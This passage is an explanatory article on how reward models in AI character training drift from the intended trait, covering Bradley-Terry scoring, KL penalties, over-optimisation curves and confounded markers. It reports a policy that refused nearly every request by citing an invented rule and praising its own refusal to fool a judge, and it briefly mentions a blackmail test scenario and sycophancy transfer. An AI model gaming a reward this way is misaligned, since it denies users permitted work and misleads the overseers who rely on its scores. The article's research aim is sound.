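# How reward models drift from the trait in AI character training

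## How is a character trait turned into a score?

Character training is the part of an AI assistant's training that gives it chosen traits, such as curiosity, warmth, honesty or playfulness, rather than skills or knowledge. Developers do part of this with a reward model, a second model that scores how well a response fits the intended character. They then train the assistant to earn high scores. The score is a proxy for the trait, so it can rise even when the trait doesn't get stronger. An assistant whose developers wanted curiosity may become long-winded, flatter users or overuse one word, because these habits also raised the score.

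Character training comes late in a model's development. A language model first learns to predict text, and since much of that text records people talking, it learns to produce many kinds of speaker. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* proposes that the later stage, called post-training, refines one of these speakers, the Assistant that answers the user. Users can also change an assistant's manner by asking for a different one in the prompt, but Lambert, in *Crafting Model Character and Products*, a chapter of a 2026 textbook, keeps the term "character training" for changes to the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine its behaviour. These changes give the model a stable persona across conversations. Character training uses the ordinary algorithms of post-training, and some of the work is mundane. Lambert mentions pipelines that remove stock phrases such as "Certainly" from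 the training data.

### Anthropic's description of 2024

Anthropic first used character training on its Claude 3 models and describes the procedure in *Claude's Character* (2024).

1. Researchers write a list of traits as sentences in the first person. One begins: "I like to try to see things from many different perspectives".
2. Claude writes messages that a person might send and that bear on a trait, for instance questions about values or about Claude itself.
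3. Anthropic shows Claude the traits, and Claude writes several different responses to each message, all in line with them.
4. Claude ranks its own responses to each message by how well they fit the character.
5. Anthropic trains a preference model on the rankings. ("Preference model" is Anthropic's name for a reward model.)

No person labels anything in these steps. Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character at Anthropic, said in a podcast interview reproduced by Lambert that the method works "without any human data". People write the traits beforehand and closely check afterwards how each one changes the model's behaviour. Anthropic says it aimed only to nudge Claude's general behaviour towards the traits and did not want Claude to treat them as rules.

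Step 3 matters because Claude had the traits in view when it wrote every response. The ranking therefore compares several attempts at the same character, and the winner may be only slightly better than the loser. Small differences between decent attempts can easily be superficial. The 2024 account gives no figures on this.

Anthropic's description of its character training stops once the preference model exists, but *Constitutional AI* (Bai et al., 2022) describes the reinforcement learning step that follows. The assistant writes responses, the preference model scores them, and an algorithm uses the scores as rewards, adjusting the assistant's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Anthropic calls its character training a variant of this method, so it presumably includes the same step.

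### What Anthropic and OpenAI have said since

Anthropic has changed how it trains Claude since the 2024 pipeline. In January 2026 it replaced its earlier list of principles with *Claude's constitution*, a long prose document that explains its reasons. Askell and Carlsmith present it as a detailed description of Anthropic's intentions for Claude's values and behaviour. When Anthropic published it, the company said that its approach had "evolved significantly" since 2023. It also said that Claude uses the document to make several kinds of training data, including rankings of possible responses, which the 2024 pipeline also used.

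*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, May 2026) describes a fuller recipe with three stages: training on synthetic documents about the constitution and stories of AI systems behaving well, then supervised training on high-quality example conversations, then reinforcement learning in a varied set of environments. The test case was an assistant that blackmails engineers in a fictional scenario, rather than a trait like curiosity or warmth, but the documents used in training describe Claude's whole character. *Claude's values across models and languages* (Anthropic, 2026) notes that each Claude model reflects a slightly different approach to character training. Anthropic's July 2026 report on Claude Opus 5 mentions crowd workers who help through "preference selection", so human choices enter Claude's training somewhere, even though the 2024 character pipeline had none. Anthropic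 says that model's post-training aims for behaviour in line with the constitution.

OpenAI has published less about method and more about intentions. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec, OpenAI's public statement of how its models should behave, as "an interface, not an implementation" that deliberately leaves out the training recipe. The same post says that personality, like some other aspects of behaviour, often needs its own techniques, and warns that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons. A month later, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) disclosed that the company had trained one ChatGPT personality, "Nerdy", with a reward signal designed for it. At least two large developers have therefore turned a character into a score. There is no public information on how much of any current assistant's manner comes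 from such a score, and Lambert judged character training "largely unexplored" in the public literature as of mid 2026.

### From rankings to numbers

A preference pair is two responses to the same prompt, one labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". A ranking can be split into pairs, so if Claude ranks four responses to a message, the ranking yields six pairs. The labels can come from a person or from a judge model, a language model prompted to compare or grade responses. In the 2024 pipeline, Claude judged its own responses.

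A judge model and a reward model can both score responses for a trait such as curiosity. The judge has a description of the trait in its prompt. An ordinary reward model has no such description; it takes in a prompt and a response and returns one number. It is trained on many thousands of pairs of responses, and it learns about curiosity only from which response in each pair was preferred.

The usual way to get from pairs to numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians proposed in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons:

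P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(score A − score B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Suppose a reward model scores response A at 1.5 and response B at 0.5. The difference is 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that the judge will choose A in 73% of comparisons. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the judge's recorded choices as probable as possible. If the judge chose A, training widens the gap a little, in proportion to the prediction's error (1 − 0.73 = 0.27). If the judge chose B, training narrows the gap by a larger amount, in proportion to 0.73.

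This formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten to every score changes no prediction. No score therefore means "curious enough", and nothing in the formula marks a point where more of a trait stops being better. The label also doesn't record why a response won. If A won and was both more curious and longer, a reward model that rewards curiosity and one that rewards length can fit the label equally well.

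### Training against the score

The policy is the assistant model that the developer trains to earn a high score. Left to maximise the score alone, it might move a very long way from the model it started as, into strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore commonly subtract a penalty for distance:

maximise: expected score − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

The expectation is an average over the training prompts and the responses the policy writes to them. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's outputs have moved from those of the starting model. To compute it, one divides the probability the policy gives each of its responses by the probability the starting model gives the same response, takes the logarithm, and averages over many responses. The penalty is the KL multiplied by β (beta). If the policy has made a response ten times as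 likely as it was under the starting model, the logarithm is about 2.3, so with β at 0.1 the penalty for that response is about 0.23 points of score.

This objective has an exact solution: the probability of each response is its original probability times e^(score/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. As a result, a bias too slight to notice in any one comparison can become a visible habit. Suppose two responses are identical except that one contains a certain word, and the reward model gives that word a bonus of 0.2 points. By the Bradley-Terry formula, this is a preference of about 55 to 45. With β at 0.1, though, the odds in favour of the version with the word go up by a factor of e^2, or about 7.4. If the starting model used the word in 1 of every 100 such cases, the optimal policy uses it in about 7. Real training rarely runs all the way to the optimum, and a higher β shrinks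 the effect, but the bias still pushes in the same direction.

The penalty measures how far the policy has moved but not in what direction, so it does not help distinguish good changes from bad ones. Becoming more curious and using more exclamation marks incur the same penalty if they change the probabilities by the same amount.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has no separate reward model. It scores a response as β times the logarithm of the same probability ratio, policy over starting model. It puts these scores into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the policy until the chosen responses are the probable winners. *Opening the black box of character training* (Lambert, 2025) presents an open-source character-training project that works this way. The score in DPO is computed from the policy, but it is still learned from pairs whose labels don't record why one response was chosen.

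### Traits and their markers

Goodhart's law holds that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. If a school wants educated pupils and rewards teachers for exam results, the results will improve, but partly because teachers drill pupils for the exam. In character training, the reward model's score plays the same role as the exam results. Researchers call such a measure a proxy, because training optimises it in place of the trait itself.

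The score stands in for a trait, which is a disposition that appears across many situations, sometimes in what does not happen. For example, an honest assistant gives an unwelcome answer when it is true, and a curious one may ask nothing because the user is in a hurry. A reward model scores one text at a time, so it cannot measure a disposition directly. It has to rely on markers, which are surface features that often accompany a trait or a good quality but are not the same thing, such as length, a bulleted list, an exclamation or a favourite word. This is unavoidable, and people also judge one another's characters from surface signs, but it becomes a problem when a marker becomes easier to produce than the trait.

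Some markers are part of the trait, while others only tend to occur with it, and a developer should treat the two differently. A humorous assistant has to make jokes, so a reward model should reward them, though not in answers about a bereavement. Thoughtful answers tend to be longer than thoughtless ones, but length can be added without thought, so a developer could remove the reward for length without losing any of the trait. Other markers are harder to handle because they are pleasant in small amounts but annoying in large ones. OpenAI, describing a favorite word of its own models, wrote that a single "little goblin" in an answer "could be harmless, even charming".

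Pairwise comparison is poorly suited to catching that last sort of problem because the judge sees only two responses. The one with the playful creature may really be the better of the two, in which case the label is correct. The word becomes tiresome because it also appears in thousands of other answers, which the judge can't see from a single pair. A reward model trained entirely on sound judgements can therefore still push a policy into a verbal tic.

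The same gap exists at a larger scale between good character and a product's appeal. Engagement is a marker of character that a company can easily measure. Many users found Claude 3 more engaging to talk to, and Anthropic thought that character training might be part of the reason. But it also said that being engaging is not the same as having a good character, and that an excessive desire to be engaging looks like a flaw.

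### Three things that "drift" can mean

People speak of a reward model "drifting" from a trait when quite different things have gone wrong.

The reward model may have learned the wrong feature from the start. If the training pairs favoured some marker alongside the trait, the reward model may have picked up the marker and been off target as soon as its training finished. Lambert found that it is easy to imprint a character on a model but hard to make data that matches one's intentions, and that attempts to enforce a personality readily go wrong in unexpected ways. A developer can in principle find this fault before training any policy by testing the reward model on pairs that separate the trait from the marker.

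Alternatively, the reward model may score the trait accurately on texts like its training data but not on the texts the policy later writes. Its weights stay fixed while the policy changes. Suppose the responses in the training pairs had zero to two exclamation marks, and within that range more marks did go with more warmth. The policy, trained to raise its score, then starts using eight. The reward model was not trained on such texts, and it may extend the trend and score them as even warmer. Tests on data like the training pairs will not reveal this error, because the reward model is still accurate on that data.

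Kutasov and colleagues report a similar case. They were choosing example transcripts for training an assistant to behave well in ethical dilemmas. Filtering the transcripts with a judge model reduced the rate of bad behaviour from 22% to 15%. Filtering by their general preference model's score did even worse, which they believe is because the model was poorly calibrated on what appropriate behaviour looks like in that setting. The case illustrates the weakness but not the full process, because the unfamiliar texts came from a new kind of task rather than from a policy that had trained against the score. The preference model was also meant for general use, not for scoring character.

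Drift can also pass from one model to the next through the training data. Developers often reuse a model's outputs as examples or preference pairs for its successor. If a reward has made a habit common in those outputs, the successor learns it by imitation, even without a reward for it. OpenAI describes such a loop in the Nerdy case, where responses generated during reinforcement learning were later used as examples for supervised training. Switching off the faulty reward does not remove the outputs it has already shaped from the training data.

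## Why can a rising score make the trait worse?

Over-optimisation is training against a proxy past the point where what the developer wants starts to get worse. Early in training, the score and the real quality of the assistant's answers usually rise together. Later, the score keeps rising while quality levels off and then falls, so a developer who watches only the score won't notice the decline.

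Over-optimisation differs from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. As Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an over-optimised policy really has become better at earning the score. The problem is what the score measures. The policy would score highly on new prompts too, so testing it on them with the same reward model would not reveal the problem.

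The experiments in this section all score general quality, such as helpfulness, good summaries or correct answers, rather than character.

### How Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the decline

Human judgements are expensive, and tracing a gradual decline takes a great many of them. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters (weights) and defined its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, with the higher-scoring response always marked as preferred. Gao and colleagues trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels, then optimised a policy against each proxy. The gold model could score any number of responses cheaply, so they could track "true" quality throughout optimisation.

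The pressure came from either reinforcement learning, which changes the policy's weights, or best-of-n sampling, which does not. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n responses to a prompt, and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. This selection also shifts the distribution of responses away from the starting model's, by a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 6 for n = 1,000 and about 10 for n = 60,000.

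Under both methods the gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two simple formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

best-of-n: gain = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(a − b log d)

Here a controls the improvement and b controls the damage that eventually overtakes it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL. The reinforcement learning curve falls more slowly, returning to its starting level at about 2.7 times its peak distance, or 7.4 times the KL. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. They think the reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

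As the proxy grew, b shrank smoothly, roughly in step with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count, and the gold score peaked higher. More data also helped, though less regularly. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved results substantially, but repeating the same ones four times made no difference.

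Policy size mattered surprisingly little. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same KL. The gap between proxy score and gold score was also nearly the same, so the more capable policy did not exploit the proxy any faster. Gao and colleagues compared only these two sizes.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement and the same decline, so a KL figure from one method is a poor guide to the other.

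Using a gold reward model in place of a person leaves out the mistakes people make when they label, such as choosing a response that only looks right. It may also make the proxies look more accurate than they are, since two reward models can miss the same flaws. Lambert describes a 2022 experiment by Bai and colleagues that is closer to the real case. They split a preference dataset in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained a policy against one of the two. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains in that model's score stopped carrying over to the other's.

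### A worked example

A hypothetical example shows how such a curve can arise. Each of an assistant's responses has some amount of a trait, T (say, curiosity), and of a marker, M (say, exclamation marks). Among the starting model's responses, T and M vary independently, and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so a negative value means less than average.

score = T + 0.5M

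real value = T − 0.5M²

The reward model scores the trait correctly but also gives slightly higher scores to responses with more of the marker. An unusual amount of the marker actually makes a response worse, and the harm grows with the square of M. At M = 0.5 the response loses 0.125 points of real value, and at M = 4 it loses 8. Among the starting model's own responses, the score still tracks real value fairly well, with a correlation of 0.73.

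The KL-penalised optimum again multiplies each original probability by e^(score/β). Write L for 1/β, the strength of the optimisation. For bell curves, this multiplication slides the curve along without changing its width. The mean of T moves to L and the mean of M to 0.5L. The average of M² is then 1 + 0.25L², which gives:

average score = L + 0.25L = 1.25L

average value = L − 0.5(1 + 0.25L²) = L − 0.5 − 0.125L²

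KL = 0.5(L² + 0.25L²) = 0.625L²

| Strength L | β | Mean T | Mean M | Score | Real value | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (no training) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 1.5 | 10 |
| 6 | 0.17 | 6 | 3 | 7.5 | 1.0 | 22.5 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 8 | 4 | 10 | −0.5 | 40 |

As strength L increases, the score rises in a straight line, while the real value peaks at L = 4 and is back where it began at L = 8. The policy adds half a unit of marker for every unit of trait throughout, so the reward model's bias stays constant, but each further bit of marker does more harm than the last. An extra unit of strength always adds 1 point of real value through the trait and subtracts 0.25L points through the marker. That loss is zero at the start, 1 point at L = 4 and 2 points at L = 8.

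T never falls in this example. At L = 8 the assistant is more curious than at any earlier point, but its answers are no better than before training because the exclamation marks offset the benefit. Real responses have limited space, so a marker may also leave less room for the trait.

Writing the value in terms of d lets us compare it with the best-of-n curve. Since KL is 0.625L², its square root d is about 0.79L, and the gain over the starting value is L − 0.125L² = d(1.26 − 0.2d). This is the best-of-n formula with a = 1.26 and b = 0.2. So a benefit proportional to L and a harm proportional to L² are enough to produce the curve's shape, though this doesn't prove that the reward models of Gao and colleagues went wrong in the same way.

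### Noise and unfamiliar text

Now suppose the marker does no harm, so real value is T. The reward model still rewards M, which raises the score without changing the value. At L = 4, the score is 5 and the value is 4. At L = 8, the score is 10 and the value is 8. A fifth of every gain in score comes from M, but the value never falls.

Gao and colleagues give the general rule. If the score equals the real value plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves, each extra point of score brings this much real value:

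variance of value / (variance of value + variance of noise)

In the example, that is 1/(1 + 0.25), or 0.8. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares over-optimisation to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. The highest-scoring response likewise tends to be one that the reward model has overrated.

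Noise could be a larger problem for character than for general quality, because responses like those in Anthropic's 2024 procedure may differ little in how strongly they show the trait. If the trait's variance falls to 0.25 and the noise variance stays at 0.25, half of any gain in score is noise.

But this kind of noise cannot make the curve fall. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to unfamiliar text, where the reward model extends a trend beyond the range in which it held.

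The worked example has the same feature. Only about 2% of the starting model's responses have M above 2, and about 3 in 100,000 have M above 4. At L = 8, the average M is 4, but preference pairs drawn from the starting model would contain almost no responses with M that high.

A reward model's mistakes matter most among the responses it scores highest, because optimisation pushes the policy towards them. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) compares patterns of error and finds that a proxy can misgrade most responses and still be useful. If it correctly ranks the best 10%, the policy's win rate comes close to the best achievable at moderate KL. If the errors are among the highest-scoring responses, the win rate may look acceptable at small KL but collapses as KL grows.

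*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that some errors, such as a constant added to every score, do no damage. Harmful errors don't always make the true reward rise and then fall. Khalaf and colleagues prove that, for best-of-n and a family of similar methods, the true reward follows one of four patterns: steady improvement, steady decline, a rise followed by a fall, or a fall followed by a rise.

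### When a KL penalty helps

A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves along the curve. In the worked example, a β of 0.25 stops the policy at the peak, while a β of 0.125 lets it continue until the entire gain is lost. The score is higher at the worse setting, so it can't be used to choose between them.

A good value of β for one reward model may also be wrong for another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, point out that multiplying all scores by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by that constant. Two reward models can therefore rank every pair of responses the same way and still produce different policies with the same β.

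Gao and colleagues found in their experiments that the penalty worked like stopping early. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, whatever the strength of the penalty, while the proxy score at any given distance was higher with a penalty than without one. They warn that this result could be sensitive to their training settings. Lambert views the penalty more favourably, holding that a higher one reduces over-optimisation at a given distance but requires more training steps. On either account, the developer still needs some outside measure of quality to know where to stop.

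*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the penalty can fail altogether when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. This means that very large errors are rare but much more common than under a bell curve, or more exactly, that their probability shrinks more slowly than any exponential. A policy can then earn a high average score by behaving almost exactly like the starting model and very occasionally producing a response with a gigantic error.

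Suppose the starting model produces a response that the reward model overrates by more than t points with probability 1/t³. One response in a billion is then overrated by more than 1,000 points. A policy that writes such responses once in every 1,000 answers raises its average score by at least 1 point, at a KL of only about 0.013. If it instead writes responses overrated by more than a million points, once in every million answers, it gains the same point at a KL of about 0.00003. If the errors followed a bell curve with standard deviation 1, gaining that point would require a KL of at least 0.5. With heavy-tailed errors, the exploit therefore adds very little to the KL penalty, and the assistant's other answers are no better than before training.

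Kwa and colleagues also proved that weakening the penalty makes the real value grow without limit if the real value has no upper limit and the errors are light-tailed and independent of it. This is the harmless-noise case, where the score is too high but quality keeps rising.

Two studies suggest that open reward models are approximately light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues examined two such models. On 16,000 texts written by a chat model, the scores of a 7-billion-parameter reward model roughly followed a bell curve. They also searched for strings with extreme scores, though they could cover only a tiny fraction of all possible texts. The best string they found was so improbable that a policy using it 1% of the time would have a KL of more than 13, and the policy would gain less than 0.03 points. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) also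 describes widely used open reward models as approximately light-tailed on familiar prompts, and its experiments had to create heavy tails artificially.

If reward models are light-tailed, the decline that Gao and colleagues measured needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues think that the features that make a reward model overrate a response also make the response worse, so errors and real value are not independent. In the worked example, the error (score minus value) is 0.5M + 0.5M², and the same marker that inflates the score lowers the value, without any extreme errors. For character training, where some markers are pleasant only in small amounts, this dependence seems a more likely danger than extreme errors.

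### Over-optimisation without a reward model

DPO over-optimises even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which apply different formulas to the same preference pairs. For each method they tried seven values of β and had GPT-4 judge how often the model's summary beat the one in the dataset.

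Win rates rose and then fell as KL grew. With weak penalties, most models did best after the first quarter of a single pass through the training data, then got worse. The smallest model began to decline almost at once. IPO was more resistant, and the largest model trained with it showed little or no decline. Correcting for length did not remove the problem.

Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. Their best-of-n formula, a quadratic in d, fitted about equally well, so the evidence for the rise and fall is stronger than the evidence for any exact equation.

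DPO goes wrong because preference pairs contain so little information about responses outside them. For example, a prompt might have three possible answers, A, B and C, and two conflicting labels, with one annotator preferring A to B and another preferring B to A. DPO then requires only that A and B become equally likely. A policy that splits its answers evenly between A and B meets this requirement, but so does one that always answers C, which nobody judged. Rafailov and colleagues show that real preference data, which cover a tiny part of all possible responses, can leave the policy unconstrained in the same way on a large scale. In a small simulation, all three methods moved probability onto sequences absent from the data.

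They also checked whether a developer could spot the decline from DPO's training statistics. Among models of the same size, how accurately a model's implicit scores ranked preference pairs had no discernible relation to the quality of its summaries.

### Do the curves hold for newer reward models?

The models of 2022 are small and old by current standards, but newer models show the same rise and fall. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the gold-model design with gpt-oss-120b, a large open model from OpenAI, as the gold judge. They trained smaller judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, on its scores and then trained three different policies against those judges. With judges that gave a score straight away, most policies eventually earned the maximum of 9 from the judge that trained them, while the gold judge's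 scores for all of them rose and then fell badly. Larger judges delayed the fall and raised the peak, but neither they nor a KL penalty prevented the fall. Scores capped at 9 cannot have heavy tails, so extreme errors cannot be the cause here.

Mathematics problems with known answers offer a firmer check than a gold model, which is still only a model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies best-of-n sampling to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Accuracy rises at first as n grows and then falls, so choosing the reward model's highest-scoring answer from a larger set of candidates eventually makes a wrong answer more likely.

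*APLOT* (2025), which proposes a different way of training reward models, reports an exception, a proxy whose gold score kept rising over the whole range of KL tested. The proxy may be sound, or its gold score may peak beyond that range.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply something that Gao and colleagues could not: a rule for how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters and their proxies between 0.6 and 4 billion. Their theory puts a ceiling on the gain in real quality:

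gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons (not the marker in the worked example), σ is the spread of real quality among responses, and p is the share of all responses that could serve as answers to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms in the brackets sets the limit. If K is well below the logarithm of the amount of data, the developer could get more improvement by raising it. If K is well above that logarithm, the policy moves further from the starting model with no more information to guide it, and risks over-optimisation. K should therefore grow with the logarithm of the amount of data.

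Aouad and colleagues increased the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, but the square root of its logarithm rose by only about 40%. The measured peaks followed the predicted pattern closely, even after the researchers added enough noise to flip a third of the labels. They tested best-of-n and a calculated version of the KL-penalised optimum, but did not train a policy by reinforcement learning.

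Liu and colleagues also tried judges that write out their reasoning before scoring. This time the gold judge's scores kept rising, but when the researchers read the responses, they found that one policy had learned to refuse nearly any request. Asked for a short essay on good habits, it cited an invented platform rule against writing essays, marked the end of its response, and then added a note claiming that the refusal was correct and well explained. The gold judge gave such responses high marks, even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against the trick. On a public creative writing benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, the same policy beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

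Gao and colleagues wrote that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model, and that their curves might break down once models could. A policy with 8 billion parameters has since manipulated a judge many times its size. A rising gold curve is therefore good evidence only if someone also reads what the policy writes.

Nobody appears to have published a curve of this kind for a character trait. To draw one, researchers would need to measure a trait such as curiosity at many points in a training run, using a measure that doesn't share the reward model's errors. The mechanism isn't specific to helpfulness, so a score for curiosity or warmth should be susceptible to the same rise and fall. We don't know where the peak would be, and the published coefficients can't be used to predict it because they change with the reward model, the data and the training method.

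## What do preference pairs teach besides the trait?

A preference label doesn't record why a response won. If the chosen responses have more of both the trait and some marker, a reward model may learn either one or a mixture of the two. Statisticians call the trait and the marker confounded.

### Three reward models that fit the same pairs

Suppose a developer wants a curious assistant. In every training pair, the chosen response is curious and has an exclamation mark, and the rejected response has neither feature. The reward model computes a weighted sum:

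score = a × trait + b × marker

Each feature counts as 1 if the response has it and 0 if it doesn't. The chosen response has both features, so it scores a + b, the sum of their weights. The rejected response has neither and scores 0, so the fit depends only on that sum. If the sum is 4, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the chosen response a 98.2% chance of winning, however the 4 points are divided between the two features.

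| Weights (a, b) | Training pair: chosen response wins | Curious without the mark beats dull with it | Both curious: the one with the mark wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 98.2% | 98.2% | 50% |
| (2, 2) | 98.2% | 50% | 88.1% |
| (0, 4) | 98.2% | 1.8% | 98.2% |

The three models differ only on kinds of pairs that are missing from the training data, so the developer would not discover the difference by collecting more pairs like the existing ones or by measuring accuracy on held-out pairs from the same source.

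If both weights start at zero, simple training would end in the middle, at (2, 2). Each update changes a weight in proportion to how much the two responses differ in that feature, so the two weights grow together. If the chosen responses had two exclamation marks and the model counted them, the marker's weight would grow twice as fast as the trait's, and the marker would account for four-fifths of the gap in score. Language models are not this simple, but an easily detected feature probably has a similar advantage over curiosity, which is hard to detect.

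One remedy is to add pairs in which the preferred response is curious and only the other response has an exclamation mark. These pairs lower the reward model's weight on exclamation marks. The best weight is zero when there are as many of these pairs as ordinary ones and negative when there are more, so adding too many makes the reward model penalise exclamation marks.

Ties avoid this problem. A tie is a pair whose responses show the trait equally, and the developer labels it at random. At (2, 2), the model gives the response with the exclamation mark an 88% chance of winning. Training raises the marker's weight slightly if the label matches this prediction (an error of 0.12) and lowers it much more if it doesn't (an error of 0.88). Over many ties the weight shrinks to zero and stays there, because the model then predicts 50%. The trait's weight doesn't change, since the responses don't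 differ in the trait.

### When the marker only sometimes goes with the trait

Real preference data are less extreme than this example. Surface cues in such data still predict which response was chosen (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, *Patterning in Practice*, 2026), so a reward model that uses them is fitting its data correctly.

How much weight does a marker get if it goes with the trait only part of the time? Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, work this out for DPO, using a model whose score is a weighted sum of features. They assume that the differences in score are small and the supply of pairs unlimited. For one trait and one marker, measured on comparable scales, their solution reduces to:

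marker weight = (2/β) × (m − r t) / (1 − r²)

Here t is how much more of the trait the chosen response has than the rejected one, on average, m is the same average for the marker, r is the correlation between the two differences across pairs, and β is DPO's penalty coefficient.

Moya and colleagues prove that if either m or r is not zero, the marker gets some weight "generically", that is, unless the terms happen to cancel. The formula does not include the number of pairs, so more data of the same kind will not help.

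The terms cancel if the labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula and depend on the trait alone, and the model can measure the trait perfectly. In that case, m equals r t and the marker gets no weight, so a correlation between trait and marker is harmless, however strong it is.

Those conditions are unlikely to hold for character. A judge may like exclamation marks, which raises m. The reward model may also measure curiosity imprecisely, and then the marker adds information that the measurement lacks. Suppose the noise in the measurement is as large as the real variation in curiosity, and the marker's correlation with curiosity is 0.8. By the same formula, the marker then gets about 1.6 times as much weight as the measurement, even though the labels depend only on curiosity.

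Moya and colleagues also ran experiments, none of them on character. They trained a small neural network on data in which irrelevant features correlated with true quality, then tested it on pairs where that correlation was reversed. It chose correctly about 25% of the time, and accuracy did not improve as they increased the training set from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. When ties made up a quarter of the training data, accuracy reached about 70%.

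In another test, Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model from Meta, chose between two hotels. Price, distance and star rating determined which hotel was better. Building age, lobby size and number of employees did not, but in the training data they correlated almost perfectly with quality. The researchers tested the model with this correlation intact, removed or reversed.

| Training data | Correlation intact | Removed | Reversed |
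|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With ties that differ little in the irrelevant features | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With ties that differ greatly in them | 92% | 83% | 87% |

The models trained with ties also saw more data, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the two kinds of tie were equally numerous and had different effects.

Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Selective Tie Learning* that ties are worth using when the model already strongly prefers one of the two equal responses, since a tie on which the model is indifferent changes nothing. One of their tests used an emoji, which is similar to a character marker. They took pairs of a safe and an unsafe response and inserted the emoji more often in the safe one for training, then more often in the unsafe one for the test. With 500 ties picked by their rule, the model chose the safe response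 68% of the time, against 59% with 500 random ties.

Ties may be easy to collect. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a post explaining the original paper, suggests letting annotators declare two responses equally good, or asking a model to change a response in many ways without changing its quality. Near-ties are good enough, and the developer doesn't need to know which markers to look for, as long as some of the tied responses differ in them.

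A judge still has to decide that the two responses are equal. If the judge mistakes length for curiosity, it will call a long, dull answer and a short, curious one a tie, and training on that tie will teach the reward model to ignore some real curiosity. In the discussion under the post, its author agreed that ties cannot take a model beyond the best judgement available when someone collects them.

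### Pairs written by two different models

The best-documented public method of character training confounds the trait with the identity of the writer. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, trained three small open models to take on 11 personas, including humorous, loving and sycophantic ones. For each persona they wrote a constitution, in this case a list of about ten statements in the first person. They then built the preference pairs as follows:

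1. A stronger model, GLM 4.5 Air, reads the constitution and answers a set of prompts in character. These are the chosen responses.
2. The model in training answers the same prompts without seeing the constitution. These are the rejected responses.
3. DPO trains the model on the resulting pairs.

The label depends only on which model wrote each response, with no judge comparing the two. As in the worked example, the chosen response in every pair therefore differs from the rejected one in everything that distinguishes GLM 4.5 Air from, say, Llama 3.1 8B, including typical length, phrasing and formatting. Anthropic's 2024 procedure avoids this problem because Claude writes both responses.

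A developer could remove much of the confounding by having the stronger model write both responses, one with the constitution and one without. The pairs would still mix the trait with other effects of the instruction, such as overacting.

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence of how much of the writer's identity passes to the trained model, in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. Their evidence comes from the general post-training of OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. In about half of its preference pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen response and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. The larger Qwen model is also far more inclined to give up a correct answer when a user objects.

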